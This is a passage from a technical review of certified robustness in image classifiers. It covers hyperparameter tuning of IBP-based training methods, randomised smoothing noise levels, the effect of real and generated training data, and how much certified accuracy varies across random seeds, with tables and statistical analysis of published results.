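| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 → 42.10 | 20.96 → 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 → 39.75 | 27.73 → 30.67 |

CROWN-IBP improved most on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the most accurate CROWN-IBP network in earlier publications had a natural accuracy of 71.52% and a certified accuracy of 53.97%. The search found one with 76.78% natural accuracy and 59.86% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues describe the gain in natural accuracy as nearly 6%, but in their table it is 5.26 points. Certified accuracy rose by 5.89 points.

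To check that their code was not responsible for the gains, they retrained networks with published settings and got results similar to the published ones.

No method was best in every setting. At 2/255, SABR gave the highest natural accuracy, up to 83.10% with a certified accuracy of 60.03%. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, with a natural accuracy of 79.10%. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP were best for certified accuracy.

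The methods' results may be so close at 8/255 because good settings make the methods more alike. At that radius, SABR needs a large box and MTL-IBP needs a large α, which brings both closer to plain IBP training. IBP benefits from including a share of the standard loss, which relaxes IBP's restrictions on the weights.

At this radius, the choice of settings can matter more than the method. The IBP networks on the front all have the same architecture and training method, but they range from 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy to 62.20% natural and 28.33% certified accuracy.

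### Which settings mattered most

Kaulen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained. For SABR and MTL-IBP, λ and α were very important on every benchmark. The training and attack radii often had a strong influence too.

For IBP and CROWN-IBP, κ was among the most important settings. Earlier methods had started with a high κ and lowered it during the ramp-up, but Shi and colleagues dropped this step and many later researchers followed them. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that dropping it was a mistake. Three IBP networks from their front at 2/255 show the trade-off, although they differ in other settings too:

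| κ at the start | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 75.26% | 54.29% |
| 0.77 | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| 0.26 | 69.18% | 55.99% |

The size of the box probably explains much of SABR's improvement on Tiny ImageNet. Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.4, while the network with 42.10% natural accuracy used λ = 0.001, which made its box a few hundred times smaller despite a slightly larger training radius. De Palma and colleagues also improved SABR markedly on this dataset through careful tuning, so a lucky hyperparameter search is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

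Better settings may exist outside the range that Kaulen and colleagues searched, which was 0.001 to 0.5 for both λ and α. On Tiny ImageNet, the best values they found were at or near the lower limit, and at 8/255 several were at or near the upper limit.

The best ramp-up length also depended on the dataset. SABR did better with a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 but with a shorter one on Tiny ImageNet. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the best networks were trained with four or five warm-up epochs, whereas earlier work had used at most one.

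A full search takes a lot of computation. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the trials took 237 hours and complete verification of the selected networks took another 1,315 hours. Half as many trials usually approximated the front well.

Using published settings and varying only α takes less compute than a full search. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α and compared the resulting networks using quick verification. At 8/255 the results were about as good as the full search's, but at 2/255 the full search found some better networks. This approach requires that someone has already tuned the other settings for a similar task.

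### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field usually choose hyperparameters using results on the test images. Mao and colleagues did so, as did De Palma and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments. The certificates remain valid, but the certified accuracy is no longer a fair estimate for new images, because the chosen hyperparameters may happen to suit the test set.

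By a rough calculation, this effect could make the best-scoring of 300 networks appear about 1.4 points better than it is. This assumes that the networks are equally good, that they make their mistakes independently, and that accuracy is about 60% on 10,000 test pictures, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points. Real networks fail on many of the same pictures, which makes the effect smaller.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating their search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images held out. They chose the settings on the held-out images and evaluated the networks on the test set. At 2/255, the resulting fronts were always worse than those tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost always. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

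However, part of the gap may come from training on less data. Holding out a fifth of the pictures leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues do not report retraining the networks on the full set after choosing the settings. Fewer training pictures would probably lower both accuracies even if tuning on the test set had no effect. Retraining with the chosen settings on all 50,000 pictures would separate the two causes.

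De Palma and colleagues also chose α for MTL-IBP, SABR and a related method on a held-out fifth of the training data. Their trade-offs on CIFAR-10 still matched the best for ReLU networks at the time. This suggests that tuning on held-out data need not worsen results much, but α was the only setting they varied in this experiment.

### The noise level in randomised smoothing

The main setting in randomised smoothing is the noise level σ. The certified radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), grows with σ if the vote share p stays the same. But more noise makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers both p and the accuracy.

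Mao and colleagues tabulate CIFAR-10 results by Lyu and colleagues (2024) for an adaptive form of smoothing, alongside the share of votes that ordinary smoothing would need. Ordinary smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 to cover every change of up to 2/255 per colour value, and a radius of 1.74 for changes of up to 8/255.

| σ | Natural accuracy | Votes needed at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Votes needed at 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
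|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73.61% | 95.9% | 48.79% | practically 100% | 0.00% |
| 0.50 | 65.47% | 80.8% | 51.98% | 99.97% | 8.96% |
| 0.75 | 57.71% | 71.9% | 44.64% | 99.0% | 11.91% |
| 1.00 | 49.96% | 66.8% | 40.71% | 95.9% | 14.07% |
| 1.50 | 39.86% | 61.4% | 31.41% | 87.7% | 14.57% |

The original list also has a row for σ = 0.12, but its certified accuracies are identical to those for 0.25, which may be a copying error.

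With σ = 0.25, no picture can be certified at 8/255, because even a unanimous vote across 100,000 noisy copies gives a radius of only about 1.0, and 8/255 requires 1.74. At 2/255, σ = 0.50 gives the highest certified accuracy. With less noise, too few pictures reach the necessary share of votes, and with more noise, the network misclassifies too many.

No value of σ is best at both radii. Raising σ from 0.50 to 1.50 increases certified accuracy at 8/255 by 5.6 points, but lowers it at 2/255 by 20.6 points and lowers natural accuracy by 25.6 points.

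## Choosing the training data

Changing the training images can change a network's robustness bounds even when the algorithm, architecture and hyperparameters stay fixed. More images usually raise certified accuracy, but the gain depends on where the images come from and on the training method.

### Why robustness can need more data than accuracy

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed tasks that are easy to learn accurately but practically impossible to learn robustly. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first d − 1 numbers are strong features, each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of them. The last number is a faint feature, equal to +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny.

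The sign of the faint feature always gives the right class, so an accurate classifier is easy to find. But an attacker can set this feature to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong features. Because the rule that assigns classes to combinations of strong features is arbitrary, knowing the class of some combinations doesn't help with the others.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and 22 strong features. These features have 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Under attack, a learner can be right on those and can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. For n training examples, the general limit is

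average robust accuracy ≤ ½ + n/2ᵈ

Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7, which keeps the limit below 51%. Their theorem says that for every n there is a family of tasks with three properties:

- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- One simple learning algorithm finds a classifier with 100% natural accuracy on every task.
- Any learning algorithm given n examples has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and training sets.

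The number of training examples needed for robustness thus grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Prach and Lampert contrast this with an earlier case from Schmidt and colleagues (2018). In that case, one training example was enough for accuracy, and the number needed for robustness grew roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

The theorem averages over all possible rules, almost all of which are lookup tables without any pattern, so it doesn't show that photographs are this hard. Photographs have patterns, and people recognise most photographs accurately despite small changes.

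Prach and Lampert also proved that an exponential amount of data is enough to learn a robust classifier if one exists. If one exists at an ℓ∞ radius of δ and all d inputs lie between 0 and 1, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples (with 1/δ rounded up) give 99% robust accuracy at half that radius. The learned classifier copies the class of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 pictures and δ = 8/255, it would need about 10⁴⁶²⁵ examples, so the result has no practical use for images.

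### Faint features in photographs

Prach and Lampert also tested whether CIFAR-10 has useful faint features. They split the pictures into principal components, which are 3,072 directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They removed some components from all the pictures, then trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left. The certified accuracies are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

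| Components kept | Share of the variation | Natural accuracy, standard network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variation, yet a standard network reaches 85% accuracy with them alone. They are almost useless for certification because a small perturbation can overwrite them. The first 16 components are strong enough to survive a perturbation but generalise badly. With them, the 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 64% on its training pictures and 31% on the test pictures.

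Like the constructed task, CIFAR-10 therefore has faint features that help accuracy but not robustness. The resemblance is only partial, because components 17 to 512 are strong enough to use and do generalise. Adding them to the first 16 nearly doubles certified accuracy.

### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert then trained two 1-Lipschitz architectures, a convolutional network and an eight-layer fully connected network, on subsets of CIFAR-10, up to the full 50,000 images. Whenever they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of epochs, so every network had the same amount of training. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. With long enough training, the two architectures performed about equally well, although convolutional networks are usually far better on images.

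More training on the same pictures helped much less, and the gains shrank as training went on. The fully connected network did not lack capacity, since without data augmentation it reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training pictures, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1. It did much worse on the test set.

A gain of 5 points per doubling can't continue forever. Prach and Lampert describe the combined results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat when there is too little data to beat guessing (the start of the CIFAR-100 curve), then rises steadily, and flattens again as certified accuracy approaches 100% (the end of the MNIST curve).

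Prach and Lampert don't know why the middle part follows the logarithm of the number of pictures, but they suggest that the result on a test picture may depend only on the few training pictures most similar to it. The chance that the n-th training picture is one of those few is proportional to 1/n. These chances add up to about the same total from n to 2n whatever n is, so each doubling of the training set would improve the result by about the same amount. The distances between CIFAR-10 pictures shrank with the size of the training set roughly as this argument requires. From the same measurements, they estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ pictures for the nearest training picture to typically be within a distance of about 1.

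### Generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers have turned to image generators for more. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added between 50,000 and 10 million pictures from a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. The diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10's training set. However many pictures they added, each epoch still consisted of 50,000, of which 70% were generated.

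They tested four Lipschitz-bounded architectures. LOT and GloroNet (here in its LiResNet form) have bounds for the ℓ2 norm, and SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net have bounds for the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) of the largest version of each, at a radius of 36/255 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Architecture | Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | + 1 million | + 5 million | + 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
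| LOT | 600 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet | 2,400 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 | 39.72 | 41.23 | 40.35 | 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |

The first million generated pictures add between 1.5 and 5.3 points of certified accuracy. Another nine million add at most 0.1 points, and ℓ∞-dist Net loses half a point. In three of the five rows, certified accuracy falls slightly between 5 and 10 million, although Brau and colleagues write that it rises monotonically with the number of pictures.

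Generated pictures also help much less than real ones. Going from 50,000 to 1.05 million pictures is about 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at 5 points per doubling, but LOT gained only 4.5. One likely reason is that the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs and can add little new information. Prach and Lampert tested up to a million generated pictures and also found that the gains faded unless the network grew. They suggest that the lower quality of generated pictures may also contribute. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite reached 78.1% with a million generated pictures, but its developers had filtered those pictures using a model trained on 940 million images, so the result doesn't show what a network can achieve with CIFAR-10 alone.

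Altstidl and colleagues use the generalisation gap to explain the plateau. This gap is natural accuracy on the training pictures minus that on the test pictures. Networks with a large gap gained most from generated data, and adding a million generated pictures nearly closed the gap. Once a network does as well on new pictures as on its training pictures, only a larger network or a better training method can improve the results further.

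The extra data also changes which images have a certificate. The best LOT network trained without generated images was certifiably correct on 6,453 of the 10,000 test images, and the best one trained with them on 6,905. The second network was certifiably correct on 698 images that the first was not, but failed to be on 246 that the first was.

### Retuning for more data

Dropout disables randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training pictures. SortNet normally uses it. Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet with and without dropout, and obtained these certified accuracies at 8/255:

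| Epochs | Dropout | CIFAR-10 only | Best result with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | yes | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| 3,000 | no | 37.44% | 41.71% |
| 6,000 | yes | 39.05% | 40.70% |
| 6,000 | no | 36.50% | 41.78% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, removing dropout lowers the result by 2.3 points after 3,000 epochs and by 2.6 after 6,000. It also widens the generalisation gap from about 4 to 13 points in the shorter runs. With generated images, removing dropout raises the result by 0.4 and 1.1 points. Altstidl and colleagues trained each network only once, and they estimate that a different random seed or a similarly small adjustment can shift the result by 0.5 to 1 point. The gains are too small to prove that dropout does harm when there is plenty of data, but dropout is clearly no longer necessary in that case.

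Adding generated images also changes the best length of training. Without them, the large LOT network reached certified accuracies of 64.53%, 64.47% and 64.39% when trained for 200, 400 or 600 epochs. With them, the same schedules gave 67.58%, 68.66% and 69.05%. A developer who tuned the number of epochs on CIFAR-10 alone would have chosen 200 and missed about a third of the gain from the generated images.

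### Bound-propagation training

Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated images with the IBP-based method MTL-IBP, and certified accuracy collapsed. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with α = 0.5, in per cent. Figures marked ≈ cover only the test images that the verifier finished within 24 hours, and one run failed with a program error. The original captions seem to swap natural and certified accuracy, since certified accuracy can't be higher than natural accuracy.

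| Generated images | Natural, 260 epochs | Certified, 260 epochs | Natural, 520 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.69 | 35.08 | 54.68 | 35.95 |
| 50,000 | 55.46 | 34.14 | 55.64 | 34.74 |
| 100,000 | 57.70 | 32.04 | 55.88 | 34.57 |
| 200,000 | ≈ 66.04 | ≈ 21.07 | 57.34 | 33.05 |
| 500,000 | ≈ 79.31 | ≈ 0.34 | ≈ 68.63 | ≈ 17.57 |
| 1 million | – | – | ≈ 79.10 | ≈ 0.54 |
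| 5 million | 94.60 | 0.00 | ≈ 94.60 | ≈ 0.00 |
| 10 million | 94.82 | 0.00 | 95.09 | 0.00 |

These zeros, unlike those for PGD-trained networks, show that the networks are fragile. Altstidl and colleagues report that the runs with 0% often finished quickly because a simple PGD attack had already found adversarial examples.

They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but they don't identify a cause. Doubling the epochs roughly doubles the number of images at which the collapse occurs. Training for 260 epochs with 500,000 images gives almost the same result as 520 epochs with a million, so the outcome seems to depend on the ratio of images to epochs. A fault in the training schedule could produce this pattern. If the program measured the ramp-up of ε in passes through the enlarged dataset while the run kept its original length, ε would never reach 8/255. The network would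 then be trained for a far smaller radius and would have high natural accuracy but little robustness. This is only a guess, but checking the value of ε at the end of training would settle it.

Even the mildest cases, with 50,000 generated images, show a loss of about one point. This result comes from one method on one dataset, so it is weak evidence that generated images always harm IBP-based training. Until someone repeats the experiment, though, there is no evidence that they help.

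### Adversarial training with hundreds of millions of images

Adversarial training keeps improving as the number of generated images grows well beyond a million. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robustness to attacks, lists several WideResNet-70-16 networks trained on different amounts of generated data, all evaluated on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Generated images | Year | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
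|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also changed over these years, so not all of the improvement comes from the data. But the 2023 network scores more than four points higher than the one trained on 100 million images, using half as many images, which suggests that image quality matters a great deal.

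In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a larger WideResNet on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. As of April 2026, this network was still first on RobustBench. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% under a stronger attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% for a vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs with generated images. RobustBench doesn't list that network, and its result could also be lower under a stronger attack.

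None of these figures is a certified accuracy. The highest certified accuracy Altstidl and colleagues reached at the same radius was 41.78%, more than 30 percentage points lower.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula to the test loss under attack of a network with N parameters trained on D generated images. For images of perfect quality, it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

Using ten times as many images reduces the middle term by 41%. For their largest network in this experiment, with 316 million parameters, the formula and their conversion from loss to accuracy give an adversarial accuracy of about 67% with 10 million images, 74% with 100 million and 79% with a billion. With unlimited data and an unlimited network, a loss of 0.48 remains, or about 90% adversarial accuracy. With one of the best generators available to them, the remaining loss was 0.56, or about 84%.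 They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Data quality also mattered in a study of ImageNet classifiers. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models with masks, colour changes and other image alterations. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of only about 3 percentage points in the attack success rate, and part of that drop may be due to the larger models that usually accompany larger datasets. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated dataset, while its closest rivals used about 155 times as much data. Because the study didn't limit the size of the alterations, its results can't be converted into robustness bounds.

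The plateau near 90% may be due more to the test than to the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong to three members of their team and the language model GPT-4. These reviewers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had changed them so much that they no longer clearly showed their original class. Some seemed to show another class, such as a horse that looked like a different animal. If people are right on all the pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, though three people from one team are a small sample. The finding also matters for certification, because at 8/255 some perturbation balls contain pictures that people would put in a different class. A certificate for such a ball would prove that the network gives the same answer for pictures that should get different ones.

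## Repeating the training with other random seeds

A training run uses random numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the pictures and often alter them, for example by rotating them slightly. The program derives all these numbers from one value, the random seed. Runs with different seeds end with different weights, even if they share an architecture and a training recipe (the algorithm, hyperparameters, data and schedule).

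The seed usually has little effect on natural accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and fewer on ImageNet. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report that Picard's ImageNet accuracy over 50 seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds. They found a far larger spread in certified robustness.

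### Ten networks per dataset

Le and Cao trained ten small four-layer ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, on MNIST. They trained another ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The networks for each dataset differed only in their seed. Le and Cao used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, without attacks or bounds, and stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars frost.

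They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test pictures, allowing five minutes for each. Hardware differences can also change a verdict, but all the runs used the same hardware. Natural accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on Mars frost. The table gives the share of pictures proved robust. For the last column, Le and Cao split the 100 pictures in half and correlated the ten networks' results on the two halves.

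| Dataset | ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
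| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

The share of pictures the verifier could certify differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst MNIST networks. If every share from 0% to 100% were equally likely, the standard deviation would be 28.9 points, and the best and worst of ten networks would differ by 82 points on average. The architecture, training recipe and natural accuracy were therefore almost no help in predicting how many pictures the verifier could certify at ε = 0.007.

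Le and Cao count a picture as robust if the network's answer is provably stable, even if that answer is wrong. This hardly matters on MNIST, but the Mars networks misclassify about 16% of the test pictures, so their certified accuracy may be lower than the figures in the table.

The verifier also uses a random seed, but this probably adds little variation to the results. *SoundnessBench* (2024) reports runs of α,β-CROWN with five different seeds. On one network, all the verdicts stayed the same, including wrong ones caused by a bug. On another, the verifier found adversarial examples for 55.6% to 66.7% of the non-robust cases, depending on the seed.

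### How a small change in radius becomes a large change in accuracy

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured the largest radius at which the verifier could still prove robustness for each picture, using 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. They took the first 100 test pictures, left out those that a network misclassified, and searched radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. The search tested two radii at a time. A proof of robustness at the larger radius also holds at the smaller one, and an adversarial example at the smaller radius also rules out robustness at the larger one.

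The networks' average provable radii ranged from 0.027 to 0.068. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. But a test on only 100 pictures can miss moderate departures. With 400 pictures the fit failed the test, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to the test being too strict for large samples. The radii of most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution either. However, explaining the spread between seeds only requires that the radii cluster around a typical value.

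If they are log-normal, with median m and a standard deviation s of their logarithms (the log-spread), then

share certified at ε = Φ(ln(m/ε) / s)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. As an invented example, take a log-spread of 0.2, which puts about two thirds of the pictures within roughly 20% of the median. Suppose one seed gives a median of 0.0065 and another gives 0.0075. At ε = 0.007, the first network has 36% of its pictures certified and the second 63%. At ε = 0.003 both would have practically 100%, and at ε = 0.015 practically none. A 15% difference in radius is worth 27 points at one ε and nothing at the others.

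The MNIST results of Le and Cao fit this explanation. Their mean share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, so the provable radii must lie close together. By a rough calculation, a log-spread of 0.12 between pictures and another 0.12 between seeds' medians would give means of 84%, 54% and 25% at the three radii, with standard deviations of 19, 29 and 24 points, close to the observed values. The seed may therefore have changed the typical provable radius by only about 12%. By comparison, PGD training raised the average provable radius of one of Bosman and colleagues' networks from 0.073 to 0.290 on training pictures.

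Even this 12% may not be a difference in true robustness, because some of the ten ResNets may have been harder to verify than others. Le and Cao do not report how many of the unproved pictures had an adversarial example and for how many the verifier ran out of time. The radii in their experiment are also far below the averages measured on MNIST by Bosman and colleagues, who used different networks and allowed up to an hour per query.

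Which of two networks ranks higher can also depend on the choice of ε. On training pictures at ε = 0.012, Bosman and colleagues could certify 100% of the pictures for one network and 93% for another. At ε = 0.04, they could certify 49% for the first and 66% for the second. Plotting certified accuracy against ε for each network would show where it falls steeply and whether the curves cross.

### Are published gains just seed noise?

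Le and Cao list the largest gain in certified robustness from each of 11 papers. The gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the highest standard deviations on MNIST (28.9) and Mars frost (11.8). They conclude that results in this field are "likely unconvincing".

That comparison takes the spread from ResNets with ordinary training and the gains from papers on certified training, Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing. The radii differ too. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is 43 times 0.007, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest Mars radius is less than a quarter of one brightness step. Le and Cao also deliberately chose radii over which the mean share falls from high to low, which is where seeds matter most.

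The evidence from Mars frost is weak. A chi-square test of whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain, gave a p-value of 0.0456. But this test used the highest of six standard deviations, and the other five were between 4.9 and 6.3. A p-value just under 0.05 is unremarkable when it comes from the most extreme of six results. On MNIST, by contrast, the spread is so large that the choice of radius cannot explain its statistical significance.

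The stopping rule ends each run at the same test accuracy, so the accuracies are close together by design and the spread in certified robustness looks especially large beside them. The runs can also end after different numbers of epochs, so the networks may differ in training length as well as random seed.

Mao and colleagues provide a more suitable yardstick. They repeated their certified training of CNN7 with three seeds per method and obtained these standard deviations of certified accuracy, in points:

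| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| SABR | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| TAPS | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| STAPS | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The largest standard deviation, 0.68, is less than a fortieth of 28.9. Three runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling the six methods gives about 0.42 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.35 at 8/255, and these estimates are more reliable if the methods have similar spreads.

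Other experiments with certified training gave similar results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained ten MNIST architectures five times each with CROWN-IBP and measured the certified error at four radii. Of the 40 standard deviations, 37 were 0.3 percentage points or less, and the largest was 0.9. The paper's appendix reports this variation for MNIST, although Le and Cao mark the paper as giving no measure of uncertainty. Jovanović and colleagues repeated IBP training with ten seeds on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Certified accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 52.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.86 points.

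Certified training probably varies less across seeds because its loss includes bounds of the kind that the verifier later computes, while an ordinary loss does not constrain them. The small networks A, B and C all had a standard loss of 0.31, although IBP could prove radii of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.17. If different seeds lead to networks like these three, the ordinary loss does not favor any of them.

Smoothing is also fairly stable. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares five training methods by the average certified radius over the test images, which does not depend on a chosen ε. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.5, the standard deviation over five seeds was between 0.5% and 4% of the average radius. Natural accuracy can vary more. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which adapts the noise to each input,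 reports standard deviations in natural accuracy of 0.40 to 1.86 points over nine runs on CIFAR-10, depending on the noise level. The certified accuracies seemed to vary less at large radii.

Most of the 11 gains are therefore too large to be explained by seed noise of this size. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and a gain of 5 points is more than eight times that. The gain of 2.04 points is less certain. It comes from a Lipschitz-bounded design, and Altstidl and colleagues estimated that a new seed or a small adjustment can shift such results by 0.5 to 1 point.

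Le and Cao's warning does apply to the gaps of a few tenths of a point that separate many recent methods. At 8/255, MTL-IBP led STAPS by 0.30 points with Mao and colleagues' fixed seed, but trailed it by 0.09 points on average over three seeds. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers also ran three seeds but reported only the best. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.35 points for a standard deviation of 0.42. A new method's best run therefore has to beat a competitor's average by more than about 0.35 points to be evidence that the method is better.

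### Keeping the best seed

A developer could train ten networks and deploy the one with the highest certified accuracy. Le and Cao reject this option because they say it turns the seed into a hyperparameter tuned after validation. They also argue that a large gain from changing only the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task, and that the advantage may vanish on new data.

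A network's certificate stays valid no matter how many other networks the developer has discarded. Choosing a network because it is easy to certify is sensible for someone who will deploy it.

If a developer trains ten networks with different seeds and keeps the best, a score for the recipe still has to include all ten, because someone who follows the recipe with a new seed should expect their average result. The best network's own score is also likely to be too high, as it is when hyperparameters are tuned on the test set, so a fair estimate requires pictures that weren't used to choose it.

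If the two halves have similar spreads, a network's expected lead over the average on new pictures is its original lead times the correlation between halves. On MNIST at ε = 0.007, a network 40 points above the average would keep about 39 of those points. On Mars frost at ε = 0.0006, a network 10 points above the average would keep about three.

Le and Cao take the weak correlation on Mars frost as a sign that certified robustness may not carry over to other data. But each half contains only 50 pictures, so at a share near 62%, sampling noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 points in each half's result. The standard deviation between seeds was only 5.9 points, so this noise could easily hide real differences between the networks. The correlation of 31.1% is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten networks, with a 95% confidence interval from about −40% to 79%. Le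 and Cao doubt that more test data would help, but larger halves would reduce the sampling noise and show whether the networks' ranking is stable.

Choosing the best of several seeds gains less with certified training. The best of ten networks is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Part of that gain is luck with the test images, and the developer has to train and verify ten networks to get it.

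### How many pictures and how many seeds

A measured certified accuracy p on n randomly chosen pictures has a sampling error of

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is about 5 points for 100 pictures and a certified accuracy near 54%, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 64%. For 10,000 pictures and an accuracy near 64%, the standard error is about 0.5 points.

Two networks can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same pictures, because only the pictures on which their results differ affect the comparison. Altstidl and colleagues' two LOT networks, for example, differed on only 944 of 10,000 pictures. The 4.5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 0.3 points, half of what two separate test sets would give.

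Averaging over more training runs reduces the effect of variation between seeds, but using more images does not. The average over k seeds has a standard deviation of s/√k, where s is now the standard deviation between single runs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* reports that, for its own experiments, reducing a standard deviation of 0.4 points to 0.1 takes 16 runs, and reducing one of 1.86 points to 0.1 takes roughly 400 (346 by the formula).

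To compare two methods whose true averages differ by d, the number of seeds needed is approximately

seeds per method ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

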